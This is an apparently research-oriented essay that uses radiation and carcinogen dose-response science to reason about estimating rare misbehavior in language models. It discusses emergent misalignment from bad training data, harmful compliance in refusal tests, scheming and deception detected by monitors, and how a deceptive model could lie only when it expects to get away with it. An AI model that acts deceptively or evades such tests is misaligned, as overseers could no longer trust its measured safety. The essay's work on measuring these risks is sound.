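The most influential human evidence comes from the Life Span Study, which follows about 120,000 people, including some 94,000 survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and 26,600 people who were outside the two cities at the time. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose from where the person was and what stood between them and the explosion. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025) reports that 80% of the cohort received less than 100 mGy and only 2% received 1 Gy or more, although people often treat this as a high-dose study.

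The results are usually reported as an excess relative risk, the proportional increase over the background rate, so a value of 0.5 means 50% more cancer. Ozasa, Shimizu and colleagues (2012), in *Studies of the mortality of atomic bomb survivors, Report 14, 1950-2003*, analyzed 86,611 survivors, 58% of whom had died. For solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and lymph), they estimated an excess relative risk of 0.42 per gray, and a straight line described the data. When they fitted a model with a threshold estimated from the data, the best estimate of the threshold was zero.

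Grant, Brenner and colleagues (2017), in *Solid Cancer Incidence among the Life Span Study of Atomic Bomb Survivors*, counted new cases instead of deaths and found 22,538 solid cancers, about 992 of which they attributed to radiation. Women's excess relative risk rose in a straight line, by 0.64 per gray. Men's curved upward, from 0.010 at 0.1 Gy to 0.20 at 1 Gy. The estimate at 0.1 Gy was half of what a straight line from zero to the 1 Gy figure would give, and its confidence interval just included zero. A linear model of both sexes combined showed a statistically significant increase even among people who received 0 to 100 mGy. This is good evidence that risk rises somewhere in that range, though a curve with a threshold at 30 mGy could also produce this result. Grant and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about the shape of the dose response ruled out definitive guidance for radiation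 protection.

Brenner and colleagues had found the opposite curvature in earlier data from the same survivors, with more risk per unit of dose at the low end. Kamiya and colleagues report that the most recent analyses suggest upward curvature in both sexes, possibly because "all solid cancers" combines diseases with different curves. A straight line fits most individual cancers adequately. Leukemia as a whole follows a linear-quadratic curve, and a threshold of 0.63 Gy fits best for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Sixty years of follow-up on a very large cohort have therefore shown that moderate doses cause cancer, and roughly how much, but not how the curve bends below 100 mGy.

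### Nuclear workers

The survivors received their doses within seconds, whereas most people accumulate theirs over years. Many critics of LNT expect slower exposure to do less harm, because cells have time to repair the damage. INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States, tests that expectation directly. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, followed 309,932 people who wore radiation badges at work. On average they received about 18 mGy over their careers. By the end of follow-up, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers.

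Mortality from solid cancer increased by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%), or about 1% for a worker with 20 mGy. The rate per gray is slightly higher than Ozasa's 42% for the survivors, although the populations and methods differ too much for an exact comparison. Jacob, Rühm and colleagues (2009), in *Is cancer risk of radiation workers larger than expected?*, had matched earlier studies of slow exposure with survivors of the same sex and age, and found 1.21 times the survivors' risk per unit of dose. Their interval, from 0.51 to 1.90, is consistent with slow exposure being half as harmful or nearly twice as harmful.

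Smoking could distort the INWORKS result if workers with higher doses also smoked more. Richardson and colleagues checked for this indirectly. When they excluded lung cancer, the estimate fell only to 46% per gray. They also found no clear relation between dose and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes but low-dose radiation is not known to cause.

They then repeated the analysis on workers' lower doses alone:

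| Range of cumulative dose | Excess relative risk per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| 0–200 mGy | 0.97 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
| 0–100 mGy | 1.12 | 0.45 to 1.80 |
| 0–50 mGy | 1.38 | 0.20 to 2.60 |
| 0–20 mGy | 1.30 | −1.33 to 4.06 |

The slope in the middle column more than doubles at low doses, which looks supralinear. The right-hand column shows the effect of the sample-size problem. Below 20 mGy, a range that includes the average worker's dose, the data are compatible with anything from a protective effect to a slope nearly eight times the overall one. Tests for curvature over the full dose range leaned toward supralinearity but did not reach significance (P = 0.11 and 0.08).

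### One chemical, two curves

Toxicologists can assign doses at random and keep everything else the same, which removes the worries about smoking studies. In the 1970s the US National Center for Toxicological Research ran the largest experiment of this kind, on about 24,000 female mice. It tested seven doses of 2-acetylaminofluorene, a chemical known to cause cancer, plus a control. The experiment is called ED01 because the researchers wanted to find the effective dose that gives tumors to an extra 1% of animals.

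Liver tumors increased almost in proportion to the dose. Bladder tumors in the same mice stayed near the background rate at lower doses and rose steeply at higher ones, as if there were a threshold. A common explanation is that the chemical damages DNA in both organs roughly in proportion to the dose, but high doses also make bladder cells multiply, which gives the damage many more chances to become a tumor.

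Measuring effects of about a percentage point or more took nearly all the mice, so even with ED01, estimates of smaller effects depend on theory. *A general dose-response relationship for chronic chemical and other health stressors*, which reanalyzes 20,328 of the animals, notes that few other chemical datasets are rich enough to compare dose-response models. The experiment does establish that a dose-response curve is specific to both the cause and the effect. By analogy, a researcher who had measured how an AI model's deception increases with the share of bad training data would still have to measure discrimination separately.

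### The argument for a straight line

Since the data cannot settle the shape of the dose-response curve at the lowest doses, the case for LNT rests on an argument about how radiation damages cells, which Brenner and colleagues set out. Radiation deposits energy along the tracks of individual electrons. At 10 mGy of diagnostic X-rays, a dose at which studies of fetuses already show harm, most irradiated cell nuclei are crossed by one track or at most a few, so far apart that they almost certainly do their damage independently. Cutting the dose to 1 mGy means that a tenth as many cells are hit, but each suffers the same kind of damage and responds in the same way. There should therefore be a tenth as many cancers.

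The argument supports extending a straight line down from about 10 mGy, but not from 1 Gy, where many tracks cross each cell and their damage can interact. A second argument, that a small dose adds to processes already causing cancer in the population, leads to a similar conclusion.

The US National Academies' committee reached the same view in its 2006 report, BEIR VII. It found the evidence consistent with a linear relationship without a threshold, and it gave weight to the fact that even a single radiation track can break DNA in several places close together, which cells often repair badly. The committee estimated that if 100 people each received 100 mSv, about one would develop cancer from that dose and 42 from other causes.

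### The argument against it

The French Academy of Sciences and Academy of Medicine reviewed much of the same research in a joint 2005 report and reached a different conclusion. They accepted that the initial damage is proportional to dose but denied that its consequences are. A tissue can lose a few damaged cells without harm, but when many are damaged, it has to repair them to keep functioning, and repair introduces errors. The rate of cancer per damaged cell would then be lower at low doses, so the academies thought LNT could greatly overestimate the risk below 100 mSv, and even more so below 10 mSv.

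The two sides disagree about whether a damaged cell's fate depends on how many other cells are damaged. If it doesn't, the step from 10 mGy to 1 mGy in Brenner's argument is hard to dispute. If it does, the curve could bend, though not necessarily in the direction the academies expected. In laboratory experiments, irradiated cells have sent signals that damage neighboring cells that no radiation track had crossed. This would make the curve supralinear, because a few hits would affect many cells and further hits would add little. Brenner and colleagues note that the evidence for such signals is stronger for alpha particles than for X-rays. There is also evidence that a small dose can make cells more resistant to a larger one, but the protection lasts only from 4 to 48 hours, and no experiment has shown that it eliminates the harm.

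Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, has made the broadest case for hormesis. He argues that low-dose benefits are common across chemicals, species and effects, and that toxicologists overlooked them because they tested so few low doses. In 2001, Calabrese and Linda Baldwin reported that 37% of 668 dose-response relationships met their criteria for hormesis. The relationships came from only 195 of the 20,285 articles they screened, about 1%, because so few articles had enough doses and adequate controls. The result makes it difficult to dismiss hormesis as a curiosity. But many of the effects were changes in things like growth or survival, and faster plant growth after a trace of herbicide is little evidence about cancer.

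The animal evidence on radiation is mixed. Brenner and colleagues compare two experiments in which mice received a single dose of 500 mGy. In one, 138 mice lived an average of 50 days longer than the controls. In the other, 1,390 mice of a different strain lived 75 days less. When irradiated animals lived longer, it was generally because fewer died early of infections and other non-cancerous diseases, so radiation could lengthen life and still increase cancer linearly with dose.

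Thresholds are easier to defend for particular diseases than for cancer in general. After radiotherapy, sarcomas (cancers of connective tissue) appear in or near the parts of the body that received very large doses, and rarely elsewhere. Brenner and colleagues suggest that connective-tissue cells, which normally don't divide, may need a large dose to start dividing. Puskin (2008), in *What Can Epidemiology Tell Us about Risks at Low Doses?*, argued that no one could yet rule out an "effective threshold" for cancer in general at the doses that matter for radiation protection. Puskin thought that combining radiobiology with studies of people who receive very small daily doses could at least test whether such a threshold was plausible.

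### The Idaho review and what counts as no effect

The most prominent recent case against the linear no-threshold (LNT) model is *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public* (Wagner, Kanter and colleagues, 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy's nuclear energy office. It mainly argues that studies have "consistently failed" to demonstrate statistically significant harm from less than 100 mSv delivered at a low dose rate. It also says that people in parts of Kerala in India and Ramsar in Iran, where natural radiation is unusually high, show no conclusive increase in cancer, and that cellular repair would explain why.

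INWORKS contradicts the central claim. Its workers received their doses slowly, and its estimate for 0 to 100 mGy is well above zero. The review also covers doses of up to 100 mSv *a year*, whereas the INWORKS figure covers less than that over an entire career. INWORKS is an observational study, so some hidden difference between workers could have produced the result. But according to *Radiation dose rate effects*, a systematic analysis of possible biases in recent low-dose studies concluded that they were unlikely to explain the increases in cancer.

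The findings from Kerala and Ramsar are weaker evidence than they seem. According to *Epidemiology Without Biology*, BEIR VII regarded the excess that LNT predicts for places with high natural radiation, 1 or 2% in the cancer rate, as too small to detect. A study there would therefore be expected to find nothing on either theory. The paper objects that this reasoning protects LNT from refutation, since its supporters can always call the missing cancers undetectable. That objection has some force below about 10 mSv, where no feasible study of adults could find what LNT predicts. It has less force at higher doses, where studies of workers and survivors could have found a flat curve and mostly did not.

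The review also cites a statement by the Health Physics Society, a professional body, that observed effects below about 100 mSv are "not statistically different from zero". This argument has a similar weakness. The interval INWORKS found for 0 to 20 mGy, for example, includes zero, but it also includes four times Ozasa's slope.

### How wide the disagreement can get

Some researchers have fitted curves that depart from LNT by far more than the factor of ten in the table above. Augustine proposes multiplying the linear prediction by a factor equivalent to 1 − e^(−r/L), where r is the dose rate and L represents the capacity for repair. The result is indistinguishable from LNT at 110 mSv a year but 482 times lower at 0.04 mSv a year. The size of that gap depends on L, which Augustine set by assuming that the risk at 2 mSv a year is a tenth of the linear figure. Augustine offers the equation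 as a starting point, since no one has measured L.

On the other side, *Low dose radiation and cancer in A-bomb survivors* (Dropkin, 2007) analyzed only the survivors who received less than 20 mSv and found a risk several orders of magnitude higher than the full cohort predicts. Dropkin fitted both the shape of the dose-response curve and the delay between radiation and death to the data, and the best-fitting delay for all solid cancers was almost 44 years. Because the dataset ends in 1990, a delay that long means the radiation received in 1945 could have affected deaths only in about the last year of the data, so the result depends on a small part of the evidence.

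In *Statistical limitations in relation to sample size* (1981), Charles Land explained that a flexible curve gives low-dose estimates that vary widely with small changes in the data, while a simple curve gives stable estimates because it relies on assumptions that may be arbitrary. In radiation science, an argument based on counting tracks and cells supports the straight line, which is needed only to extrapolate from about 10 mGy down. In contrast, the company in the earlier example would have to extend its line across a thousandfold difference in the share of bad data, using a single measurement at the highest share.

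## When a small cause has a proportionally small effect

The argument from radiation tracks doesn't apply to language models, but the other argument for a straight line, that a small dose adds to a process already causing cases, doesn't depend on radiation. Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976) worked it out for cancer-causing chemicals in *Fundamental carcinogenic processes and their implications for low dose risk assessment*. This argument is the best theoretical reason to expect a small amount of bad training data to do proportionally little harm. But it only shows that the curve is straight close to zero, where the slope can be thousands of times lower than that of a line drawn from a strong case.

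### Adding to a process that already exists

Suppose a process with intensity s₀ already causes some cases of a disease, and the rate of cases is a smooth function H of the intensity. A dose d of a new chemical raises the intensity to s₀ + βd, where β is the chemical's potency. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth curve near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives the new rate:

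H(s₀ + βd) = H(s₀) + βd·H′(s₀) + ½(βd)²·H″(s₀) + …

H(s₀) is the background rate, and the remaining terms are the extra cases. When d is small, d² is far smaller, so the extra cases are about βH′(s₀) × d. They are proportional to the dose as long as H′(s₀), the slope of the curve at the background intensity, is positive.

The background can make an otherwise curved response nearly straight at low doses. Suppose H(s) = s², roughly what you'd expect if a cell needed two separate mutations to become cancerous, with β = 1. With no background, the rate is d², so a hundredth of the dose does a ten-thousandth of the harm. With a background intensity of 1, the extra rate is (1 + d)² − 1 = 2d + d². At a dose of 0.01 that is 0.0201, nearly all of it from the 2d term, so the extra rate is almost exactly proportional to the dose.

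A small dose can still have a proportionally small effect when individual cells have thresholds. Crump and colleagues point out that if thresholds differ between cells, and some lie near the background level, a little more of the chemical pushes a few more cells past their thresholds. About one American in five developed cancer, so the background was already large.

A curve that is straight near zero can still bend at higher doses. In the example with a background of 1, a dose of 10 produces an extra rate of 120. A straight line from that point to zero predicts an extra rate of 0.12 at a dose of 0.01, six times the true figure. Crump and colleagues calculated a limit on this error that holds however many steps a cell needs to become cancerous. If the extra rate at the high dose is p times the background rate, the line overstates the harm of a very small dose by a factor of at most p/ln(1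 + p). This factor is 1.44 if the high dose doubles the rate (p = 1), but 21.7 if p is 100. They concluded that a straight line is a reasonable and slightly cautious estimate unless the background is extremely small, and gave angiosarcoma, a rare cancer linked to vinyl chloride, as a possible exception.

Misbehavior in language models would be a much more extreme exception. If a model misbehaves once in a million answers and a strong dose raises that rate to 30%, then p is about 300,000, and the line could overstate the harm of a tiny dose by a factor of 24,000.

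The line can also understate the risk, as Richard Peto, a co-author of the 1976 paper, later showed with mice. Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, gave mice single doses of a carcinogen, followed in some animals by a treatment that promotes tumors. In those animals, a dose 30 times smaller had an effect only three times smaller, because all the doses had nearly saturated the skin's response. A straight line from the high doses would have understated the risk at very low doses by a factor of ten or more. A strong case that misbehaves in nearly every answer could mislead researchers in the same way, since a much weaker cause might have produced nearly the same rate.

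### Whether bad training data add to an existing tendency

Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, set out what the background argument requires. The exposure must cause the same disease as the background cases, through the same process, and even a tiny exposure must change that process enough to make some healthy people ill. They accept that this is plausible for chemicals that damage DNA, because a mutation either happens or doesn't, and a single altered cell can grow into a tumor. They argue that it is usually wrong for other diseases, because the body compensates for small disturbances until they overwhelm it.

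A language model's answers depend on chance events, as in the cancer case. One unlucky token early in an answer can make the rest of it harmful. At temperature 1, no token has zero probability, so every harmful answer has some background probability. The probabilities also vary smoothly with the activations, so slight steering changes them only slightly. Training is harder to analyze because each update depends on the ones before it, and a small change in the data could in principle produce a quite different model.

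There is good evidence that the tendency exists before anyone adds bad data. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the initial training on text, and could still steer the finished assistant toward these traits. Later training mostly reduced the traits, and evil and sycophancy fell when developers trained the model on people's preferences between answers.

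Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning on bad data uses such directions. Removing the reckless-persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. This supports the idea that bad data act through something the model already has. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character.

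Nadaf also measured something close to the slope H′(s₀) by calculating, before any training, how the first update on insecure code would change the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. The slope was positive, and usually a little steeper than for the same code in an educational setting. But it was positive for all the real text Nadaf tried, and ordinary chat data pushed the model in that direction more efficiently than insecure code did. The slope predicted which prompts would shift most during training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. This relationship was as steep after 20 steps as after 375, though, so it provides little evidence about how the shift grows with more training.

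The background argument would be less applicable if a rival account is right. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data both shifts the assistant toward an existing bad character and degrades the model's ability to portray different characters distinctly and consistently. If that damage produces some of the misaligned answers, part of the effect comes from a process with no counterpart in the original model, and the curve for that part could start out flat.

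On balance, a positive slope at zero is plausible for emergent misalignment. Its size is unknown, and even the background rate of misbehavior in the original model is usually too low to measure. In Nadaf's tests, the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts before fine-tuning.

### Linear on which scale?

A researcher who assumes that misbehavior grows linearly with dose also has to specify which measure of misbehavior does. If it is the probability of misbehavior, each unit of dose adds the same number of percentage points. If it is the logarithm of that probability, each unit of dose multiplies the probability by the same factor.

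Suppose the background rate is one in a million and a full dose raises it to 30%. If the probability is linear in the dose, 5% of the dose adds 5% of the increase, which gives a rate of about 1.5%. The full dose multiplies the rate by 300,000, so if the logarithm of the probability is linear in the dose, 5% of the dose multiplies the rate by 300,000^0.05, or about 1.9. The rate is then about two in a million, roughly 8,000 times lower than 1.5%.

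| Share of full dose | Bad answers per million, probability linear | Bad answers per million, logarithm linear |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 50% | 150,000 | 548 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 15,000 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 1.1 |

For the company with 0.1% bad data, the straight line from 20% predicted 200 bad answers per million. With a background rate of one in a million, the logarithmic line predicts 1.01 per million, so the bad data would make almost no difference.

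Both curves satisfy the background argument. Close to zero, the logarithmic curve is nearly straight even on the ordinary scale, and each 1% of the dose adds about 0.13 bad answers per million. On the other line, each 1% adds 3,000 per million. The ratio of these two increases is exactly the factor of 24,000 from Crump's formula, because a logarithmic line is the limit of Crump's models as the number of steps grows.

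These two curves are much easier to tell apart than the ones in the radiation dispute. At half the dose, about 15 answers in a hundred would be bad under one curve, and almost certainly none under the other. A researcher who has built one strong case can therefore rule out at least one of the curves by building a second case at half the dose and sampling a hundred answers.

### Extrapolating along a blend of two models

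The best evidence for the logarithmic scale comes from an experiment on refusals. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimated how often Qwen 3 4B, an open model with four billion parameters, complies with harmful requests that it almost always refuses. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, uses a second version of the model that complies often, made by removing the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing.

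A logit is the score a model gives to each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. At every step, Pernice and Aranguri computed the logits of both models and blended them:

blended logits = (1 − t) × target's logits + t × unsafe model's logits

They then drew the next token from the blend. Here t is the dose. At t = 0 the blend is the target model, and at t = 1 it is the unsafe one. (Pernice and Aranguri number the path the other way round.)

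The procedure for each harmful request is as follows:

1. Starting at t = 0.05, raise t in steps of 0.05 and sample 10 answers at each blend, until at least half of them comply.
2. From there, go back toward the target model and sample a larger number of answers at each blend, between 13 and 100, until a blend produces no compliant answers.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to t = 0.

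Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the rate was nearly linear wherever compliance was below 50%. Above that, the curve flattened.

To check the predictions, the researchers sampled 100,000 answers from the target model for each of 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. They focused on requests that the model refused in each of 100 answers, and divided these by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. They then measured how well each method sorted the requests into these two groups. Logit Path Extrapolation did as well as ordinary sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers. It also beat importance sampling, which draws answers from the unsafe model and reweights them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to harmful answers.

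The factor of 30 applies to sorting requests, not to estimating their rates. The score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen request with some compliance ranks above a randomly chosen one with none. It would be the same if every estimated rate were ten times too high. Pernice and Aranguri also plotted individual predictions against the rates in the 100,000 answers, which is more direct evidence about accuracy.

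The fit leaves out any blend for which no answer complies, which probably pushes the estimates up. A blend with a true compliance rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no compliant answers out of 100. When it produces at least one, its measured rate averages about 1.6%.

Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the method needs a second model in which the behavior is common, and that the straight line is an observation that may not hold in other settings.

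### Why the line is nearly straight

The mathematics of blending two probability distributions shows when to expect such a line. Let P(o) be the probability that the target model writes the complete answer o, and Q(o) the probability that the unsafe model does. The geometric path between them gives each answer the probability

π(o) = P(o)^(1 − t) × Q(o)^t / Z(t),

where Z(t) is the sum of P(o)^(1 − t) × Q(o)^t over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rate of misbehavior r(t) is the same sum over bad answers only, divided by Z(t). Its logarithm is therefore a difference between two logarithms:

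ln r(t) = ln[sum over bad answers] − ln[sum over all answers].

Now let L(o) = ln[Q(o)/P(o)], which is large when the unsafe model is much more likely than the target to write o. Differentiating P^(1 − t) × Q^t with respect to t multiplies it by L. The slope of each logarithm is therefore the average of L over the answers in that sum, weighted by their probabilities in the blend:

slope of ln r(t) = (average L among bad answers) − (average L among all answers).

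The line is straight as long as this gap stays constant. In the case of refusals, the unsafe model is far more likely than the target to write compliant answers, so compliant answers have a high L and refusals have a low one. If all compliant answers to a request become more likely by about the same factor, the gap hardly changes as long as they remain rare.

It shrinks as they become common, because the average over all answers then includes many bad ones. Writing the average over all answers as a mixture of bad and good ones gives

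slope of ln r(t) = (1 − r) × [(average L among bad answers) − (average L among good answers)].

At a 50% compliance rate the slope is half what it would be near zero, which explains why the curve flattens and why Pernice and Aranguri exclude the highest rates. Some flattening remains below 50%. For example, suppose L has one value for all bad answers and another for all good ones, and the true rate in the target model is one in a million. A line through the blends with rates of 50% and 1% would predict about four in a million. Fitting the logarithm of the odds, r/(1 − r), would avoid this error, because its slope has no factor of (1 − r).

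A more serious error arises if the target model misbehaves in a different way from the unsafe one. Suppose the unsafe model complies with full instructions, while the target sometimes reveals the key ingredient while refusing. As the blends approach the target, full instructions become rarer along a straight line, reaching one in 10 million answers at the target. Leaks occur once in 50,000 answers in every blend. They would be too rare to notice in the blends where full instructions are common, so the line would predict a rate of one in 10 million at the target, when the true rate is about 200 times higher.

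Averaging over prompts causes the same kind of error. Suppose two prompts both have a rate of 30% in the unsafe model, but in the target model one has a rate of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion. Each follows its own straight line on a logarithmic scale. Their average rate in the target is about one in 2,000, but extending the average's slope from the unsafe end gives one in a million, which is 500 times too low. Pernice and Aranguri avoid this by fitting each request separately. A researcher who extrapolates a published misalignment rate can't do that, because the rate is already an average over questions. The error will be largest if the target model misbehaves in only a few contexts.

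Blending token by token also only approximates the geometric path. The exact path rescales the probability of each complete answer once, by Z(t), while token-by-token blending rescales at every token. The first rescaling is the same for all answers to a prompt, since they all start from the same text. Later rescalings differ between answers and give extra weight to those that pass through points where the two models strongly disagree. The approximation should therefore be good if the models disagree mainly about how to begin, such as whether to open with an apology or with the first instruction. It could be poor for a long task in which they disagree repeatedly.

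*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a follow-up method that starts by exaggerating the difference between two models, as Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* does to bring out rare behaviors. It then estimates both the rate and the slope from a single batch of answers, using the token probabilities that the models compute as they write. This avoids sampling at several blends, but those samples would show whether the line bends. Without them, the estimate is right only if the slope at the exaggerated end is typical of the whole path.

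### Internal shifts as a measure of dose

Blending requires a matching unsafe model. A company without one might instead measure how far training has moved its model's activations in the direction of a bad trait, and treat that distance as the dose. Such a direction is called a persona vector. To find one, researchers average a model's activations when it is prompted to show the trait, then subtract the average when it is prompted to suppress it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced this method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they showed that these vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces.

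Later work confirms that stronger steering usually produces more of the trait, within limits. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that trait scores rose steadily with steering strength, although traits such as dependability were near their ceiling before steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two open models. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits responded to steering, 24 were already strong and barely changed, and one resisted. In gpt-oss-20b, only 18 responded.

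The effects of different traits often did not add up, so a model's total dose of several bad influences is not simply their sum. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of 19 general traits. In 40 of the 171 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each was steered alone.

Gpt-oss-20b refused to produce the examples needed to find an "evil" vector, so Zeng and colleagues took one from a version that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding it to the original model raised the average evil score to 62 out of 100 at the most effective layer, with a standard deviation of 44. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 49, so most answers must have been either very evil or hardly evil at all. In some of the remaining refusals, the model detected in its written reasoning that it was heading toward harmful content and changed course. This resembles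 the compensation that Rhomberg and colleagues describe in the body. A model that can correct itself might fully offset a small disturbance and fail only under a large one.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the size of an internal shift predicts the rate of misbehavior. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved copies during training. For each model, they fitted the relationship between shift and misalignment rate on some datasets, then used it on others to predict which copies would give misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. Predictions from an "evil" persona vector missed only 3.7% of the copies above that threshold but flagged 25.5% of the rest.

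The distance that fine-tuning moved a model's activations was, on its own, a poor predictor of how often the model gave misaligned answers. Two fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model moved equally far along the main direction of change, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. In a controlled comparison, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either reckless or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the sensible answers moved the activations 72% as far as the reckless ones did, but no model trained on sensible answers gave misaligned answers more than 0.5% of the time.

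Predictions improved when Nghiem and colleagues tracked seven traits together, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A linear regression on the seven shifts missed 16.6% of dangerous copies and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. A random forest, which can fit curves and interactions, missed 1.8% and flagged 2.0%, so the rate of misbehavior is evidently not a simple linear function of these internal shifts. The fitted relationship also did not transfer reliably to other models. The random forest missed every dangerous copy when applied without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though refitting it on data from that model reduced the misses to 16.4%.

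### Which behaviors can be extrapolated

For emergent misalignment, the background argument gives some support to comparisons between small doses. If a company's bad data add to a tendency its model already has, and the amount is small enough, then removing half of the bad examples should remove about half of the extra misbehavior. But the argument can't be used to calculate the amount of extra misbehavior from a strong case at 20%. Persona vectors don't make that calculation possible either, because they have so far been tested at rates of several percent and need to be recalibrated for each model.

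Researchers can extrapolate much further for refusal failures. A developer with a less safe version of its model can rank harmful requests by how likely the model is to comply, even when compliance is rarer than one in a thousand. The evidence comes from one small model and one way of making it unsafe. A helpful-only version might differ from the finished product in many more ways than a version with a single direction removed, and the gap in L might then change along the path.

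Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the method to any behavior that a test can mark as pass or fail, including the outcome of a long conversation. The slope formula holds for any such behavior on the geometric path, but it doesn't guarantee a constant slope. Strategic deception, in which a model misleads people in pursuit of a goal, is a much harder case than refusal. A refusal failure is usually visible in the answer, and the unsafe model and the target both respond to the same plain request. A deceptive model would have to recognize an opportunity and perhaps keep up a false story over many steps, and a judge would have to notice the lie. A developer could build an unsafe version that lies constantly and blend it with the target, but the blends that lie often might lie indiscriminately. In that case, a straight line through those blends couldn't be used to estimate how often the target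 lies if it does so only when it expects to get away with it.

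## Thresholds, and tests too small to see an effect

When researchers dilute bad training data with good data, they often reach a point below which they see no misaligned answers. The bad data may have no effect below some threshold. But every test has a detection limit, so the rate of misaligned answers may instead rise smoothly from zero dose and stay too low to show up until the dose is large. The difference matters for a product with many users. If a model gives a billion answers a day, a rate of one in 100,000 means 10,000 misaligned answers a day, whereas below a true threshold the bad data would cause none.

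### How rare a behavior a test can reveal

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each answer, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one case needs that number to be 0.05, so

n ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

To have a 95% chance of seeing misbehavior at least once, a tester needs about 300 answers if it occurs in 1% of them, 3,000 if it occurs in one in 1,000, and 3 million if it occurs in one in a million. After n answers without misbehavior, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

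Suppose the company with 600 bad examples among 600,000 has sampled 300 answers and found nothing wrong. Linear extrapolation from the insecure-code experiment gives a predicted rate of bad answers of 2% if the rate depends on the number of bad examples, and 0.02% if it depends on their share. If the true rate were 2%, a sample of 300 would be clean only about once in 400 tries, so the company can reject that prediction. To reject 0.02%, it would need about 15,000 clean answers.

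Published tests have the same limits. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* gives several examples, including a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained not to scheme, which never misgraded in 2,800 attempts. That result is compatible with any rate up to about 0.11%. In a larger test, a monitor flagged 0.17% of OpenAI o1's answers to 100,000 prompts as deceptive. A test with 1,000 answers would have had an 18% chance of finding no deception.

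A clean result also covers only the questions the testers asked. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of Betley's eight questions, which gives a detection limit of just under 0.4% for the average misbehavior rate over those eight. Even if a tester drew eight questions at random from everything users ask, and none of them ever elicited misbehavior, up to 31% of users' questions still could, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/8)).

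A single bad answer is also weak evidence that bad data had an effect, since the model might have given it without any bad data. A researcher needs roughly 20,000 answers from each model to show that bad data raised the rate of bad answers from 0.1% to 0.2%, according to the same sample-size formula as in the radiation studies.

### An apparent threshold that moves

A smooth curve can look like a threshold. Suppose a model misbehaves once in a million answers at zero dose and half the time at full dose, and that the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), rises in a straight line in between. Every dose above zero then raises the rate of misbehavior. The table shows the dose at which testers would have a 95% chance of seeing any misbehavior.

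| Answers sampled | Detection limit | Dose at which misbehavior appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 75% of the full dose |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 41% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 25% |

A researcher who sampled 1,000 answers at each dose could easily report a threshold a little above half the full dose, but with 100,000 answers would put it at a quarter of the full dose. A true threshold would not move as the sample grew, so repeating a test with many more answers is a good way to distinguish one from a smooth curve whose low end the smaller test missed. Even the larger test can't rule out a smooth curve with effects too small for it to detect.

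### Diluting bad data with good

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that were bad. When they mixed correct health advice with subtly incorrect advice, misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect advice. With secure and insecure code, it appeared only at 75% insecure code, and even then it was mild. They used 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, a stricter rule than Betley's. Elsewhere in the paper, 0.1% corresponds to a single answer, which suggests about 1,000 answers per model and a detection limit near 0.3%. Misalignment could therefore have risen smoothly with the share of bad examples and passed the detection limit at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

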